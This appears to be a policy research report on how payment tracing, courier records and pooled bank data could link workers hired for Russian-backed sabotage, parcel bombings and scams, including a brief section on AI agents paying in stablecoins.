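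They also disagree about intent, and RUSI's reading seems better. RUSI describes the payment chains as simple and says the handlers preferred speed to security. Anyone paying many people from a large balance has to split it into small payments. The steps may have been meant to hide the source, but the ledger cannot show why someone moved money.

### Three saboteurs and one broker

A participant in RUSI's workshop who works in the tracing industry gave the clearest example of payments linking separate workers. Three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in USDT from the same wallet. The participant attributed the case to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Analysts traced the payments to one source, probably a broker in Ukraine who exchanges cash for cryptocurrency.

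One address paid three people, and anyone who knew the address could see all three payments. Linking them does not require the common-input heuristic or a guess about which output is change. The link would hold even if the saboteurs had used different phones, Telegram contacts and names for their handler.

But RUSI gives no names, dates or addresses, so outsiders cannot check the case. The account also does not show whether the three were working on one project. They may have shared only a handler, or only an agency that used the same broker for unrelated jobs.

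The closest published measurement covers payments by crime victims rather than payments to workers. In *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases*, Haslhofer, Hanslbauer and colleagues (2023) examined cryptocurrency payments in crimes reported to prosecutors in Bavaria. They could connect 41% of 34 investment fraud cases and 96.9% of 1,793 cases of sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish intimate pictures. According to Complexity Science Hub, the research institute where Haslhofer works, cases counted as connected if victims had paid the same address, paid addresses in the same group, or sent money that later reached the same account.

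The method would work in the other direction, from several workers back to one payer. The percentages may not apply here, though, because the blackmailers sent spam to huge numbers of people and all the victims in the study had already reported a crime. Most recruits have good reason not to report who paid them.

### Turning the link into a live alert

RUSI suggests that brokers' repeated use of the same wallets could help police identify new saboteurs in real time. Police would first need the payment address of one known saboteur, perhaps from a seized phone. A tracing company could then identify the broker's wallet and watch for new payments from it. An exchange that received one of these payments could tell police which customer it was for, and police could compare that person's travel and contacts with recent incidents.

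According to RUSI, tracing companies understand the payments and police know about the people, but they have no standard way to share this information. Banks face the same problem when they try to pool transaction data. Authorities usually identify a handler's wallet only after an arrest, and cross-border requests then take much longer than the payments themselves. RUSI calls this difference the "speed gap."

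An alert that came after a payment could still help. Handlers usually pay after the job, so the alert would be too late to prevent that job but might prevent the next one. The Ukrainian teenager Vlad, for example, had received two payments before his handler asked him to plant a bomb. Pavan received his bitcoin before he had done much.

The main difficulty is that the broker also makes payments for other customers. If a broker made 2,000 payments in a month, three of them to saboteurs, an alert on every payment would have a precision of 0.15%. If 400 of the payments were between $500 and $1,500, an alert limited to that range would have a precision of 0.75%. Limiting it further to new recipients in countries with recent sabotage might leave 40 people, including all three saboteurs. Precision would then be 7.5%, but the alert would still flag 37 innocent people, and its $500 minimum would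 have missed Pavan, whose first payment was only $130.

Many of those 37 might be refugees, migrants sending money home or freelancers with foreign clients. Others might be criminals of another kind. Bloomberg's *Cash-for-Crypto Laundromat Used to Fund Marsalek’s UK Spy Ring* (2025) reports that British police say Russian intelligence used a money laundering network to help fund a spy ring in the UK. That network was part of an operation that moved billions of dollars, so most of its customers were presumably not spies.

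A match with a broker's wallet therefore seems to be strong enough evidence for a closer look but far too weak for an arrest. It would be stronger evidence if the broker were small. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined the wallet of a currency exchange in the back of a Kyiv deli. The wallet had moved hundreds of thousands of dollars in about five weeks, in transactions averaging roughly $15,000. That implies only a few dozen transactions, so three payments of $1,000 would be fairly easy to notice.

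### Where the trail stops

A ledger can show every step of a payment without showing who was behind it. Some of Pavan's money led back to a mining pool, in which thousands of people combine their computing power to earn new bitcoin and share the proceeds. The pool's operator may know which member received a particular payout, but the ledger doesn't show it. Exchanges cause a similar problem because they pool deposits, so a customer may not withdraw the same coins they deposited.

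The trail can also lead to the wrong company. In 2022 a Dutch fraud victim hired a tracing firm, which followed his money to an address at the exchange Huobi, now HTX. His lawyer needed a court order to learn who was using the address, and in November 2023 HTX revealed that the user was another exchange, Kyrrex. ICIJ reported that Kyrrex eventually named customers, but their accounts were empty and some had registered with false details. A Kyrrex founder told ICIJ that warnings from tracing companies can arrive weeks or months after a transaction.

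*Cash desks*, which swap cryptocurrency for cash outside an exchange's order book, are probably the most serious gap in tracing these payments. In a Kyiv casino, ICIJ's reporter exchanged 1,200 USDT for $1,200 after giving only an anonymous Telegram username. Yevhenii Panchenko, a senior officer in Ukraine's national police, told ICIJ that such desks are a convenient way for Russia to pay its operatives in the country.

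Identifying a cash desk on the ledger usually requires someone to visit it, make a transaction and record the address. Richard Sanders, a volunteer for the Ukrainian police, has contributed more than 11,200 labeled addresses to Chainalysis's tool, many from such visits. But a visit can take an hour, and a desk can create a new address in a moment. One desk in Dubai told Sanders and the ICIJ reporter that it changed addresses every 10 to 15 days.

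RUSI recommends requiring cash desks to keep fixed cryptocurrency addresses, or at least addresses that investigators can audit. That would make the labels last much longer, but only at desks that complied. Enforcement has increased since ICIJ's reports. Crystal Intelligence, another tracing company, lists raids on eight sites in London and the loss of 47 Canadian licenses.

Some payments never reach a regulated company. Banks and other regulated businesses must send the authorities a *suspicious activity report* about a doubtful transaction. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, noted in July 2026 that no company has this duty when two people transfer cryptocurrency directly between their own wallets.

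Payments between companies are better covered, at least on paper. Under FATF's "Travel Rule," a company that transfers cryptocurrency must pass on the names of the sender and recipient. Of 109 jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey, 91 had passed laws to apply the rule, but 55 of those had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on it. (FATF's own summary describes these 55 as "almost half," but they are 60%.)

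Other payments never appear on a blockchain. Pavan told police he received $2,000 in cash before leaving Donetsk, more than three times what he later got in bitcoin. The teenager who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius received a used car instead of the €10,000 he had been promised, according to RUSI. Workshop participants also described payments through lawyers and acquaintances' bank accounts, as well as recruits who were never paid and so could not be linked to each other by tracing payments.

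### When AI agents pay in stablecoins

AI agents can now make stablecoin payments themselves. Coinbase's x402 system lets an agent that reaches a paid service sign a transfer and receive the data immediately, with "no account, no invoice," according to the wallet company Fireblocks. Google leads a separate project, the Agent Payments Protocol. The law firm Fenwick explains in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that such projects are partly meant to make it possible to prove that a user authorized an agent's payment.

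The main change for a marketplace like RentAHuman is that it may no longer have a payment card as evidence of who a requester is. An agent with its own wallet can pay a worker without a bank having checked the person behind it. AMLBot's *AI Agent Stablecoin Payments* adds that the ledger records the transfer but not who approved it or what task the agent was doing. AMLBot benefits from this concern because it sells compliance software, but its description of the ledger is correct.

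The payments remain visible, so an analyst could still link workers whom an agent had paid from one wallet. Most payments that agents make for data may be worth less than a cent, so a transfer of several hundred dollars to a person would also stand out. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze money in a wallet, but nobody can freeze bitcoin held in a person's own wallet.

It may be harder to tell why a payment was made. CertiK's *Stablecoin Compliance in the Age of Agentic Commerce* describes an AI agent that lost its memory in a crash, misread a social media post as a request and sent money that nobody could get back. No compliance system flagged the transfer. If investigators had later found the payment in a suspicious chain of transactions, they might have assumed the agent's owner intended it.

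AI agents could also make payment chains more complicated. RUSI found that Russian handlers chose simple payments because they were quick, but software can add extra steps with little delay. FATF warns that criminals may use AI to design the routes their money takes.

The consultancy KPMG notes that US requirements to identify customers and report suspicious activity have not changed for companies that handle payments by agents. These requirements would help identify an agent's owner if the agent got its money from an exchange that had checked the owner's identity, but would help much less if the money came from a cash desk.

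## Parcels and couriers: the 2024 DHL fires

Anyone who posts a parcel has to give a sender and a recipient, whereas cryptocurrency ledgers record wallet addresses instead of names. On July 19, 2024, a man in Vilnius, Lithuania, posted four parcels with hidden incendiary devices through the carriers DHL and DPD. Three of them caught fire over the next three days. Both companies had records of the parcels from the start, so the case shows what a carrier can know before a fire.

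### Three fires in three days

According to the indictment, as summarized in Lrytas' *Vilniaus apygardos teisme pradėta garsinti DHL padegamųjų siuntų bylos medžiagą* (2026), two parcels went toward the United Kingdom by DHL cargo plane and two toward Poland by DPD truck. Early on July 20, the first went up in flames at Leipzig airport, where workers were soon to put it on a delayed flight to Britain. BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026) reports court testimony from Philippe Bauer, a DHL security director, that the plane should have left at 5:30 and that the parcel ignited at 5:43.

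The second parcel burned in a DPD truck in Poland the following night. The third ignited at a depot in Minworth, Birmingham, on July 22, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Counter terrorism detectives identify Russian involvement in cargo fires*. The fourth malfunctioned, and officers seized it intact. The fires injured nobody. According to the indictment, they caused damage of nearly €400,000 in Britain, €126,000 in Germany and almost €62,000 in Poland.

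Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, counts 22 suspects in Lithuania and Poland and says they are suspected of working for Russian military intelligence, the GRU (*Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks*, 2026). Moscow denies involvement. Five men are on trial in Vilnius and face up to ten years in prison, according to The Star's *Russia's GRU believed to be behind 2024 European parcel blasts* (2026). They have pleaded not guilty, and in mid-October 2026 the court was still going through the case file. Police describe the five as operatives and intermediaries and say the organizers are in Russia, out of reach, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026).

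### Who carried the parcels and what they knew

*Crossing NATO Lines*, a joint investigation by Flis, Gielewska and colleagues at several news outlets, found that the plot had already failed once. On June 24 an unknown sender used a courier company to send a package from Narva, on Estonia's border with Russia, to a parcel locker in Riga. A retired Russian submarine commander then asked old navy friends to find somebody who could take it to Vilnius, supposedly for his relatives. One of these friends was godfather to the son of Vasilijs Kovacs, a Ukrainian living in Latvia, and asked Kovacs. In Vilnius another man divided the contents into four parcels in a rented flat. Aleksandr Šuranovas, a Lithuanian in his fifties who was supposed to post them, couldn't find the flat, and the organizers called off the attempt.

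The package then traveled through Kaunas and Poland and returned to Riga from Moldova in the luggage hold of a tourist coach. Kovacs drove it to Vilnius again on July 17. According to the source behind Reuters' *Sex toys and exploding cosmetics* (2025), Vladyslav Derkavets, a Ukrainian living in Poland, packed the four boxes and gave them to a man (Šuranovas) in a Vilnius park on July 19.

| Person | Alleged part | What he says or seems to have known |
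|---|---|---|
| Vasilijs Kovacs | Drove the package to Vilnius twice | Says he was only moving massage cushions; a relative says he grew suspicious and at first refused the second trip |
| Daniil Jencius | Took SIM cards to Kaunas; on one trip, collected a bag of creams and sex toys from a warehouse and hid it in a park | Knew the work was illegal and thought it might involve drugs |
| Vladyslav Derkavets | Packed the parcels and activated the devices | Denies the charges, but the alleged task would be hard to do in ignorance |
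| Aleksandr Šuranovas | Posted the parcels | Says he had no idea what was inside |
| Alexander Bezrukavyi | Arranged test parcels to North America | Denies any part in a plot or knowledge of one |

Jencius told the court that he had advertised online, offering to carry goods between Lithuania and Russia, and that a man calling himself Tomas had replied. He earned about €500 a trip. Despite his formal plea, he said he admitted everything except knowing that he worked for a terrorist group. Prosecutors link the creams in his bag to the parcels, but they never found out what the SIM cards were for.

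According to Šuranovas's account in the BBC's *Inside the Russian explosives plot that sent incendiary parcels to the UK*, a contact known as HK offered him €150 for a couple of hours' work. In messages the BBC saw, Šuranovas complained that the handover seemed dodgy and asked once whether the delivery was legal. HK assured him that it was and advised him not to ask too many questions.

There are reasons to doubt Šuranovas. Flis and colleagues report that the teenager who set fire to the IKEA store in Vilnius had received similar explosives from him. In 2016 a Danish judge rejected his claim that he was only the driver in a stolen credit card case. Even so, his messages suggest that he knew little about these particular boxes, and a moderator reading them would have seen an uneasy man agreeing to post cosmetics.

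### What the carriers had on record

The table draws on testimony reported by BNS, the BBC's interview and case documents, and a Wall Street Journal report relayed in BroBible's *DHL Fire Suspected To Have Been Part Of Russian Plan*.

| Record | What existed before the fires | What investigators learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A false name, and security video of the man at both companies | His real name |
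| Recipients | Addresses in London, Birmingham and Warsaw | The British recipients were fake, though the addresses were real |
| Payment | A debit card, which Šuranovas says was his own | HK had sent about €500 in cryptocurrency for postage |
| Contents | Cushions, cosmetics, sex toys and tights | Some of these items hid the devices |
| Route | Each DHL parcel's journey and exact position in its container | Which parcel had started the Leipzig fire |
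| Earlier shipment | A package from Narva to Riga, with a different courier company | It belonged to the same plot |

DHL's contents check was more thorough than any check a labor marketplace does. A clerk looked at every item in the boxes and sealed a leaking tube of cream without realizing what was in it. The X-ray equipment also missed the devices.

Linking the parcels at the counter would have been easy but nearly useless, because people often post several at once. One man handed DHL two boxes with similar contents, and two more went to DPD the same day. If Šuranovas did pay with his own card, the name on it didn't match the sender's, which is slightly odd but would also happen if an assistant posted something for an employer. His bank may have been the only company with a record of both purchases, and it would have seen two ordinary postage charges.

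These records became much more useful after the first fire. The Leipzig container held 140 parcels, and Bauer said DHL can use parcels' recorded positions to identify the ones nearest to where a fire started. A search for other parcels from the same sender could then have led DHL to the one bound for Birmingham, which burned about two days later and caused the most damage. It is unclear how quickly DHL identified the burned parcel, so two days may not have been enough. To stop the fire in Poland, DHL would have needed to warn DPD within about a day.

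The organizers also seem to have followed the parcels' progress. HK wanted Šuranovas to phone DHL and ask why one had stalled in Leipzig. Customers routinely ask about delayed parcels, but in this case the question might have helped investigators find the sender.

Investigators found only later that the coordinators were linked to earlier arson attacks, including the one on IKEA, and that there had been a series of test parcels. According to Reuters, Polish prosecutors accuse Bezrukavyi of arranging shipments of sneakers and clothes from Warsaw to Washington and Ottawa so that the group could learn how carriers handled such parcels and how long delivery took. The BBC reports that these shipments came after the July fires and that two more parcels went from Amsterdam to the same addresses.

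The repeated addresses are probably the best link that shipping data alone could have revealed. Two parcels of clothes sent from different countries to one address are usually innocent, for instance when relatives send birthday presents. But an analyst who already knew about the fires would have had good reason to look at them.

### How advance cargo screening works

Authorities examine data on some air cargo before a plane takes off. The practice grew after October 2010, when terrorists in Yemen sent bombs hidden in printer cartridges toward the United States. The US program, Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS), began as a pilot that year and became mandatory in 2018. The EU's Import Control System 2 (ICS2) began covering post and express parcels in 2021 and other air cargo in 2023.

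The two systems work in much the same way:

1. Before loading, the carrier sends the authorities the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, a description of the goods, the number of packages, the weight and the waybill number (the shipment's reference number).
2. Software compares these details with risk rules and intelligence. Customs and transport security officials do this together in the United States, while in the EU the work falls to the customs authorities of the countries concerned.
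3. If something is missing or looks suspicious, officials ask the carrier for more information or order it to screen the parcel more thoroughly.
4. If they believe there may be a bomb, they tell the carrier not to load the parcel. Otherwise it can fly.
5. Carriers also file fuller data before arrival, which customs officers use to decide what to inspect.

Neither system covered the four parcels from Vilnius. ICS2 applies to goods entering the EU, but two of these parcels were leaving it and the other two stayed inside it. ACAS applies only to cargo bound for the United States, so it should have covered the test parcels to Washington, but those contained only clothes and shoes.

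Both systems decide on one consignment at a time, though officials don't necessarily consider each in isolation. The US customs agency's Automated Targeting System, for example, compares cargo data with watchlists and earlier records, so it could in principle detect an address that had appeared before. The authorities keep their risk rules secret, and there is no public evidence that either system searches for groups of harmless-looking parcels from apparently unrelated senders.

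### Tighter rules after the fires

Bauer told the court that DHL's precautions had been inadequate and that the company tightened its rules afterward, though BNS gives no details. In August 2024 the German government warned businesses that more such parcels might be in circulation, according to FLYING's *‘Lucky Coincidence’ Thwarts Alleged Russian Attack on DHL Flight*.

The United States made the changes most relevant to linking senders. In August 2024 its Transportation Security Administration tightened the rules for cargo from Europe and some neighboring countries, with more emphasis on whether the carrier already had a business relationship with the sender. US customs has also added data fields to ACAS that are needed to link accounts, including phone numbers, email addresses, the age of a customer's account and how often the customer ships.

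An established customer poses less risk than a stranger using a false name, but the rule also affects most people who post a present abroad, because they have no shipping history. The organizers could also have built up a shipping history, since Šuranovas said they had asked him about sending three or four parcels a month.

Britain began requiring safety and security declarations for goods from the EU on January 31, 2025. If the rule had been in force in July 2024, British officials would have received data on the two DHL parcels, though for a short flight the data isn't due until departure. The false sender and ordinary contents would probably not have worried them. ICS2 expanded to road and rail freight in 2025, but a package in a coach's luggage hold, like the one from Moldova, could easily go undetected by a system built for declared freight.

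Parcels within the EU still don't go through ICS2. Extending it to them would cover shipments like the two to Poland, but would also require customs data on a vast number of domestic and cross-border purchases. More narrowly, when a parcel catches fire, carriers could immediately search for others from the same sender, card or phone number and alert their competitors. Few searches would be necessary, so even a rule with many false positives would be manageable.

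### Drivers sent to scam victims' homes

A courier app lets a requester send a driver to somebody else's door within minutes. On March 25, 2024, Uber driver Loletha Hall went to a house in South Charleston, Ohio, to collect a package. The resident, 81-year-old William Brock, had received scam calls demanding $12,000 in supposed bond money for a relative. ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio* reports that the same scammers had summoned Hall. Brock believed she had come for the money and shot and killed her.

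Newsday reports that a jury convicted Brock of murder. A judge later sentenced him to 21 years to life in prison, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘There Are No Winners’*.

Uber could see the account that ordered the trip, the pickup address and the driver's movements, but not the phone calls, so the request would have looked like any other delivery. Neither Brock nor Hall had enough information to understand what was happening. Brock knew about the calls but not that Hall was an ordinary driver, and Hall knew nothing about the person who had sent her except that they were a customer in an app.

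Uber banned the account after the killing and helped investigators, according to Fortune (2024). The company does not appear to have announced any change in response. In September 2024 it expanded a rider check across the United States. The check compares names and phone numbers with outside databases, and riders who pass get a "verified" badge. Uber presented this as a general safety measure for drivers. It could deter people from using invented names, but a scammer with a stolen or rented account might still pass.

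A link check could look for one account, card or phone number that sends drivers to several unrelated homes and has every package delivered to the same place. Small businesses collecting returns would also match, but they would usually have older accounts and a recognizable address. The check would need several pickups before it found anything, so at best it would protect later victims.

There are no good public figures on how often scammers use ride-hail drivers. The FBI counted more than $55 million in losses between May and December 2023 from scams in which couriers collected cash or precious metals. That figure includes couriers of every kind, many of them probably accomplices, so it is little help in estimating how often scammers hire drivers through apps.

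### Workers as observers

Workers can notice things that never reach a database, such as a frightened customer or a strange handover. Uber bars customers from sending money through its package service, and drivers can refuse or cancel trips that seem unsafe. But a driver usually sees only the outside of a package. Drivers can report problems through the app, though Uber publishes little about how often these reports concern suspicious packages or how its staff respond.

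The evidence from the parcel plot is mostly discouraging. Kovacs was suspicious but gave in to his son's godfather. Šuranovas grumbled but accepted the job. Jencius thought he might be carrying drugs, which gave him a reason to stay away from the police. The DHL clerk had no such reason, but examined the contents and found nothing to report.

Workers sometimes stop a crime. In February 2020, a taxi driver in Roseville, California, was driving a 92-year-old woman to withdraw $25,000 for a supposed tax debt. He suspected a scam and took her to the police, who persuaded her not to pay. The driver had time to talk to the victim and hear the whole story, so he had a much better chance of stopping the crime than a courier who spends thirty seconds at a door.

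Dividing a project among more workers does give the orchestrator one disadvantage, because each additional worker is another person who might report something. If each of *n* workers independently has a probability *p* of reporting, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of five workers has a 5% chance of reporting their job, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 67%. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often workers report such jobs. Workers given dull errands like collecting chairs would probably report less often than those asked to carry a sealed box to a stranger.

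A single vague report is also weak evidence. A platform could wait until two workers had complained about related jobs, which would greatly reduce false positives. But if each of five workers has a 20% chance of complaining, the probability of at least two complaints is only about 26%. It would fall further if the workers used different platforms, since each company might receive one complaint and close it.

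Platforms could encourage reports by paying workers for time spent on a job they abandon in good faith, and by not letting the cancellation hurt their ratings. When a worker reports a job, staff could search for other tasks with the same address, phone number or payment card. This would still miss many projects, but a worker's suspicion about a particular job is better evidence than a coincidence among thousands of ordinary orders.

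## Banks that analyze transactions together

People who launder money (hide where illegal money came from) spread their transfers among several banks, so each bank sees only part of the activity, much like platforms that each receive one worker's complaint. Some banks have tried analyzing their payments together, and researchers have measured how much this might help.

### What one bank sees

Launderers pass money through many accounts to make it hard to trace from the crime to the person who spends it. Some of these accounts belong to *money mules*, people who receive money and send it on, sometimes without knowing that this is illegal.

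Suppose fraud victims pay €90,000 into an account at bank A. The fraudster sends €30,000 to each of three mules, who use banks B, C and D. Each mule keeps €1,000 and sends the rest to a company with an account at bank E. Bank B sees a customer receive €30,000 and pay €29,000 to a company two days later, which could be someone buying a car with money borrowed from a relative. Bank E sees a company with three paying customers. But anyone who compared the records of banks A and E would find the same three names in both.

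Criminals launder an estimated €16 billion a year in the Netherlands, often through networks spread over several banks, according to AML Intelligence (2023). Most banks look for laundered money using fixed rules about the size, frequency or origin of payments. *Project Aurora* (2023), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, cites estimates that 90–95% of the resulting alerts are false positives.

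### Project Aurora

Researchers can rarely get real payment records from several banks, because privacy law restricts sharing them. The Aurora team therefore created *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate real ones. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The team first mapped their usual payers and payees, such as employers, shops and relatives abroad. It then generated payments from this map and compared their overall patterns with real statistics.

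The team added laundering schemes to this ordinary traffic. In the more complex ones, money leaves one account, spreads through widening layers of other accounts and then converges on a final account. The mules keep a small share at each step.

The team tested a set of fixed rules and four machine-learning models on payments from single banks, whole countries and all six countries together. The best model was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as from each account's own payments.

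With only one bank's data at a time, the fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and the machine-learning models found more than twice as many. With data from all six countries, the graph neural network found about 80%.

BIS describes the overall result as finding up to three times as many launderers, with up to 80% fewer false positives. This compares old rules at single banks with a new model on pooled data, so it combines the effects of better models and pooling. Nearly half or more of the gain in detection came from the better models, which a bank could use without sharing data. Pooling had a clearer effect on false positives than on detection. For every 100 false positives from the rules, most of the models trained on labeled examples produced about 60 with one bank's data and about 25 with a whole country's.

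Banks would be reluctant to hand over all their customers' payment records in readable form, so the team also tested ways to protect the data. It first tried encrypting everything with a method that allows calculations on encrypted data, but the files became too large to process. It then encrypted only the details that identify people and added random noise to the rest.

| Arrangement | What leaves the bank | Launderers found | Fewer false positives than with the rules |
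|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, with fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | — |
| Banks train one model together | What the model learned | 60–70% | 40% |
| Each country pools its banks' data | Protected payment data | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| Each country pools data, and countries train one model together | Protected payment data, within the country | About 70% | More than 75% |
| All six countries pool their data | Protected payment data | About 75% | 80% |

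Protecting the data seems to have lowered detection by about five percentage points, since the best model had found 80% without protection. This is a fairly small loss if the protection works.

Banks that only trained a model together found many individual launderers but tended to miss the connections between them. Task platforms would face the same limit, because a jointly trained model might help each platform recognize a suspicious requester but wouldn't show that the same requester had posted related jobs on other platforms.

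### Project Hertha

Companies that run payment systems already see transfers among all the banks that use them. In *Project Hertha*, published in June 2025, BIS and the Bank of England tested whether such a company could help banks without receiving more information about their customers.

The payment company in the experiment saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, along with codes in place of the sender's and recipient's identities. Its model gave every account a risk score, which the account's bank could use in its own monitoring. The bank knew much more about its own customers, including their cash and card payments, but could not see the wider network.

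The synthetic data, modeled on the United Kingdom, covered 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks and 308 million payments over a year. The team added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds. It trained the models on seven kinds and held back the other three to test how well the models handled schemes they hadn't seen.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment company alone | Together |
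|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of scheme used in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New kinds of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

About 1% of the accounts were illicit, and each model flagged the riskiest 1%. The number of flagged accounts roughly equaled the number of illicit ones, so each percentage in the table is both the recall and the precision. Even when the banks and the payment company worked together, about half of the accounts they flagged were innocent.

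The gain from working together was much smaller in Hertha than in Aurora, probably because Hertha measured it against banks that already used good models. The gain was largest for schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks, and detection accuracy doubled for some of these. The payment company's data helped much less with schemes that involved few accounts or relied partly on cash.

Hertha also tested models that flagged unusual behavior without learning from past examples. On the payment company's data, these found only 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for models trained on known cases. This suggests that divided projects would be hard to detect, because platforms have almost no confirmed cases to train a model on.

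The banks did best when they learned from past investigations which of the payment company's warnings to trust. This requires staff to investigate accounts and report what they found, so a platform would need investigators as well as a model.

### What synthetic data cannot show

In both projects, the researchers decided what laundering looks like and then tested whether a model could find it. Real launderers may behave differently, and would probably change their methods once banks started catching them. Aurora's team assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, that no scheme lasts more than 14 days, and that every bank records the same details, with none missing. Hertha left out business accounts, though launderers often use companies.

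Synthetic data also includes a complete list of the illicit accounts. A real bank has no such list, so it cannot calculate its recall, the share of illicit accounts it detects.

Precision also depends on the base rate. In a million accounts like Hertha's, about 10,000 would be illicit. The joint system would flag 4,900 of them along with 5,100 innocent accounts. If only 100 of the million were illicit and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 49 of them and still flag about 5,150 innocent accounts. Precision would fall from 49% to just under 1%, and divided projects are probably even rarer than 100 in a million.

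BIS considers real-world tests essential. One is under way in Singapore, where a trial combines data from five banks to detect scams. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2026), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced the trial in May.

### Three arrangements in practice

Real banks have shared information under quite different rules in Singapore, the Netherlands and the United States.

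| | COSMIC (Singapore) | TMNL (Netherlands) | Section 314(b) (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Six large banks | Five founding banks | Registered financial institutions and their associations |
| What triggers sharing | Several warning signs about one customer | Nothing; banks pooled payments routinely | Suspected money laundering or terrorist financing |
| Results | 461 additional reports and two networks found in the first year | No comparable public figures | No comparable public figures |
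| Status | Expanding | Banks decided to wind it down in 2024 | In use |

COSMIC is an online platform that MAS and the six banks launched in April 2024. Sharing is voluntary. It covers three risks in business banking: the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation (MAS, 2024). A bank may share information about a customer only when the warning signs reach a set threshold. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*, the law behind COSMIC also contains safeguards for confidentiality and for legitimate customers.

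FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) has the best figures on COSMIC. In its first year, COSMIC led banks to file 461 additional suspicious activity reports, involving more than 1.6 billion Singapore dollars (about US$1.2 billion), and to close 1,152 accounts. The information banks shared directly exposed two suspicious networks, and further checks by MAS and the banks exposed several more.

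These results are encouraging, but they measure suspicions rather than proven crimes. FATF doesn't show how many of the reports led to a conviction, so COSMIC's precision is unknown. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reported in August that Singapore plans to add more banks and types of risk within two years. Singapore will also allow sharing in "significant cases," according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*.

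ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 to search their combined payments for suspicious patterns. They replaced customers' identities with codes and concentrated on business accounts. From the start, the banks expected the Dutch parliament to change the law to allow full joint monitoring, as Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) explains.

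EU law halted that plan. In February 2024, a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL's method conflicted with the EU's coming Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. The banks reached the same conclusion and decided that July to wind TMNL down, according to O'Donoghue (2024), *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) lists TMNL among initiatives that "failed," but the banks gave a legal reason for closing it, so the closure is not evidence that joint monitoring missed launderers.

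Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. They must first register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, and check that the other institution has registered too. They can share information before firmly concluding that a payment is suspicious. However, they may not tell each other whether they have filed a suspicious activity report.

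### What EU law will allow

RUSI's workshop report on sabotage financing places the EU's new rule on sharing partnerships in the sixth anti-money-laundering directive. The rule is actually Article 75 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2024. It applies from July 10, 2027, and lets banks and other regulated businesses exchange information about customers and their transactions under several conditions:

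- Members must notify their supervisors, who check the partnership's safeguards before any sharing begins.
- Members must assess the risks to people's privacy beforehand, record each exchange and protect the data.
- They may share information only about customers who present a higher risk, or about whom they need more information to decide whether they do.
- They may share the results of AI analysis only if people have adequately supervised it.
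- They must make their own assessment before refusing or dropping a customer because of shared information.

The limit on which customers a partnership may discuss probably made TMNL's approach unworkable, because TMNL pooled the payments of customers nobody suspected.

The same limit matters for detecting divided projects. COSMIC, Section 314(b) and Article 75 mostly help banks that already have doubts about a customer. TMNL could in principle have noticed a group of customers who each looked normal on their own. A platform would need to do the same to find an orchestrator's jobs. Article 75 leaves a little room for this because a bank may ask others about a customer whose risk is still unclear, but it needs some reason to ask.

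### Surveillance, closed accounts and unread reports

The main objection to pooling everyone's payments is that it puts millions of innocent people under surveillance. Payments can reveal a person's illnesses, religion and politics. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority warned that the bill to allow joint monitoring would lead to mass surveillance by banks.

Supporters reply that encryption and codes can hide people's names until there is good reason to look. Hertha's design also uses only data that payment companies already hold. But BIS acknowledges in the Aurora report that encrypted data is not necessarily anonymous, because someone with the key or outside information may still be able to identify people. Even with perfect encryption, a computer would still be checking everyone's payments.

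Innocent customers may also lose their accounts, because closing an account may be cheaper for a bank than investigating the customer. According to the Aurora report, a director of a large bank told a financial supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the profit from an ordinary customer. In Singapore, a MAS program to improve controls at major banks led to 2,676 closures in the second quarter of 2024, compared with 318 in the same quarter two years earlier.

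COSMIC addresses this with a rule that banks should not drop a customer solely because of information from the platform, even if the customer is on its watchlist, according to The Edge Singapore. MAS also says it will weigh the planned expansion against the risk of unnecessary closures, Fintech News Singapore reports. These protections are sensible, but there is no public count of how many of the 1,152 closed accounts belonged to innocent people, so it is hard to judge whether the rules work.

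Critics also argue that banks send the authorities far more reports than anyone can use. A bank risks a penalty for missing a crime but seldom for reporting too much, so it has a reason to report anything doubtful. FATF suspects this may explain why some low-risk businesses in Singapore file a relatively large number of reports.

Singapore's financial intelligence unit, which receives reports from banks and other businesses, passed on 30,918 of them, or 11%, during the period FATF examined. Of the reports it passed on, 17% started an investigation (about 19 of every 1,000 filed) and 14% supported an existing one (about 15 of every 1,000 filed).

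The other 966 remain in a database, and one may become important when a later report names the same person. Software sorts the reports, so staff don't need to read every one in full. FATF concluded that the unit's intelligence supports investigations to a good extent, but wanted better use of it for serious crimes other than fraud.

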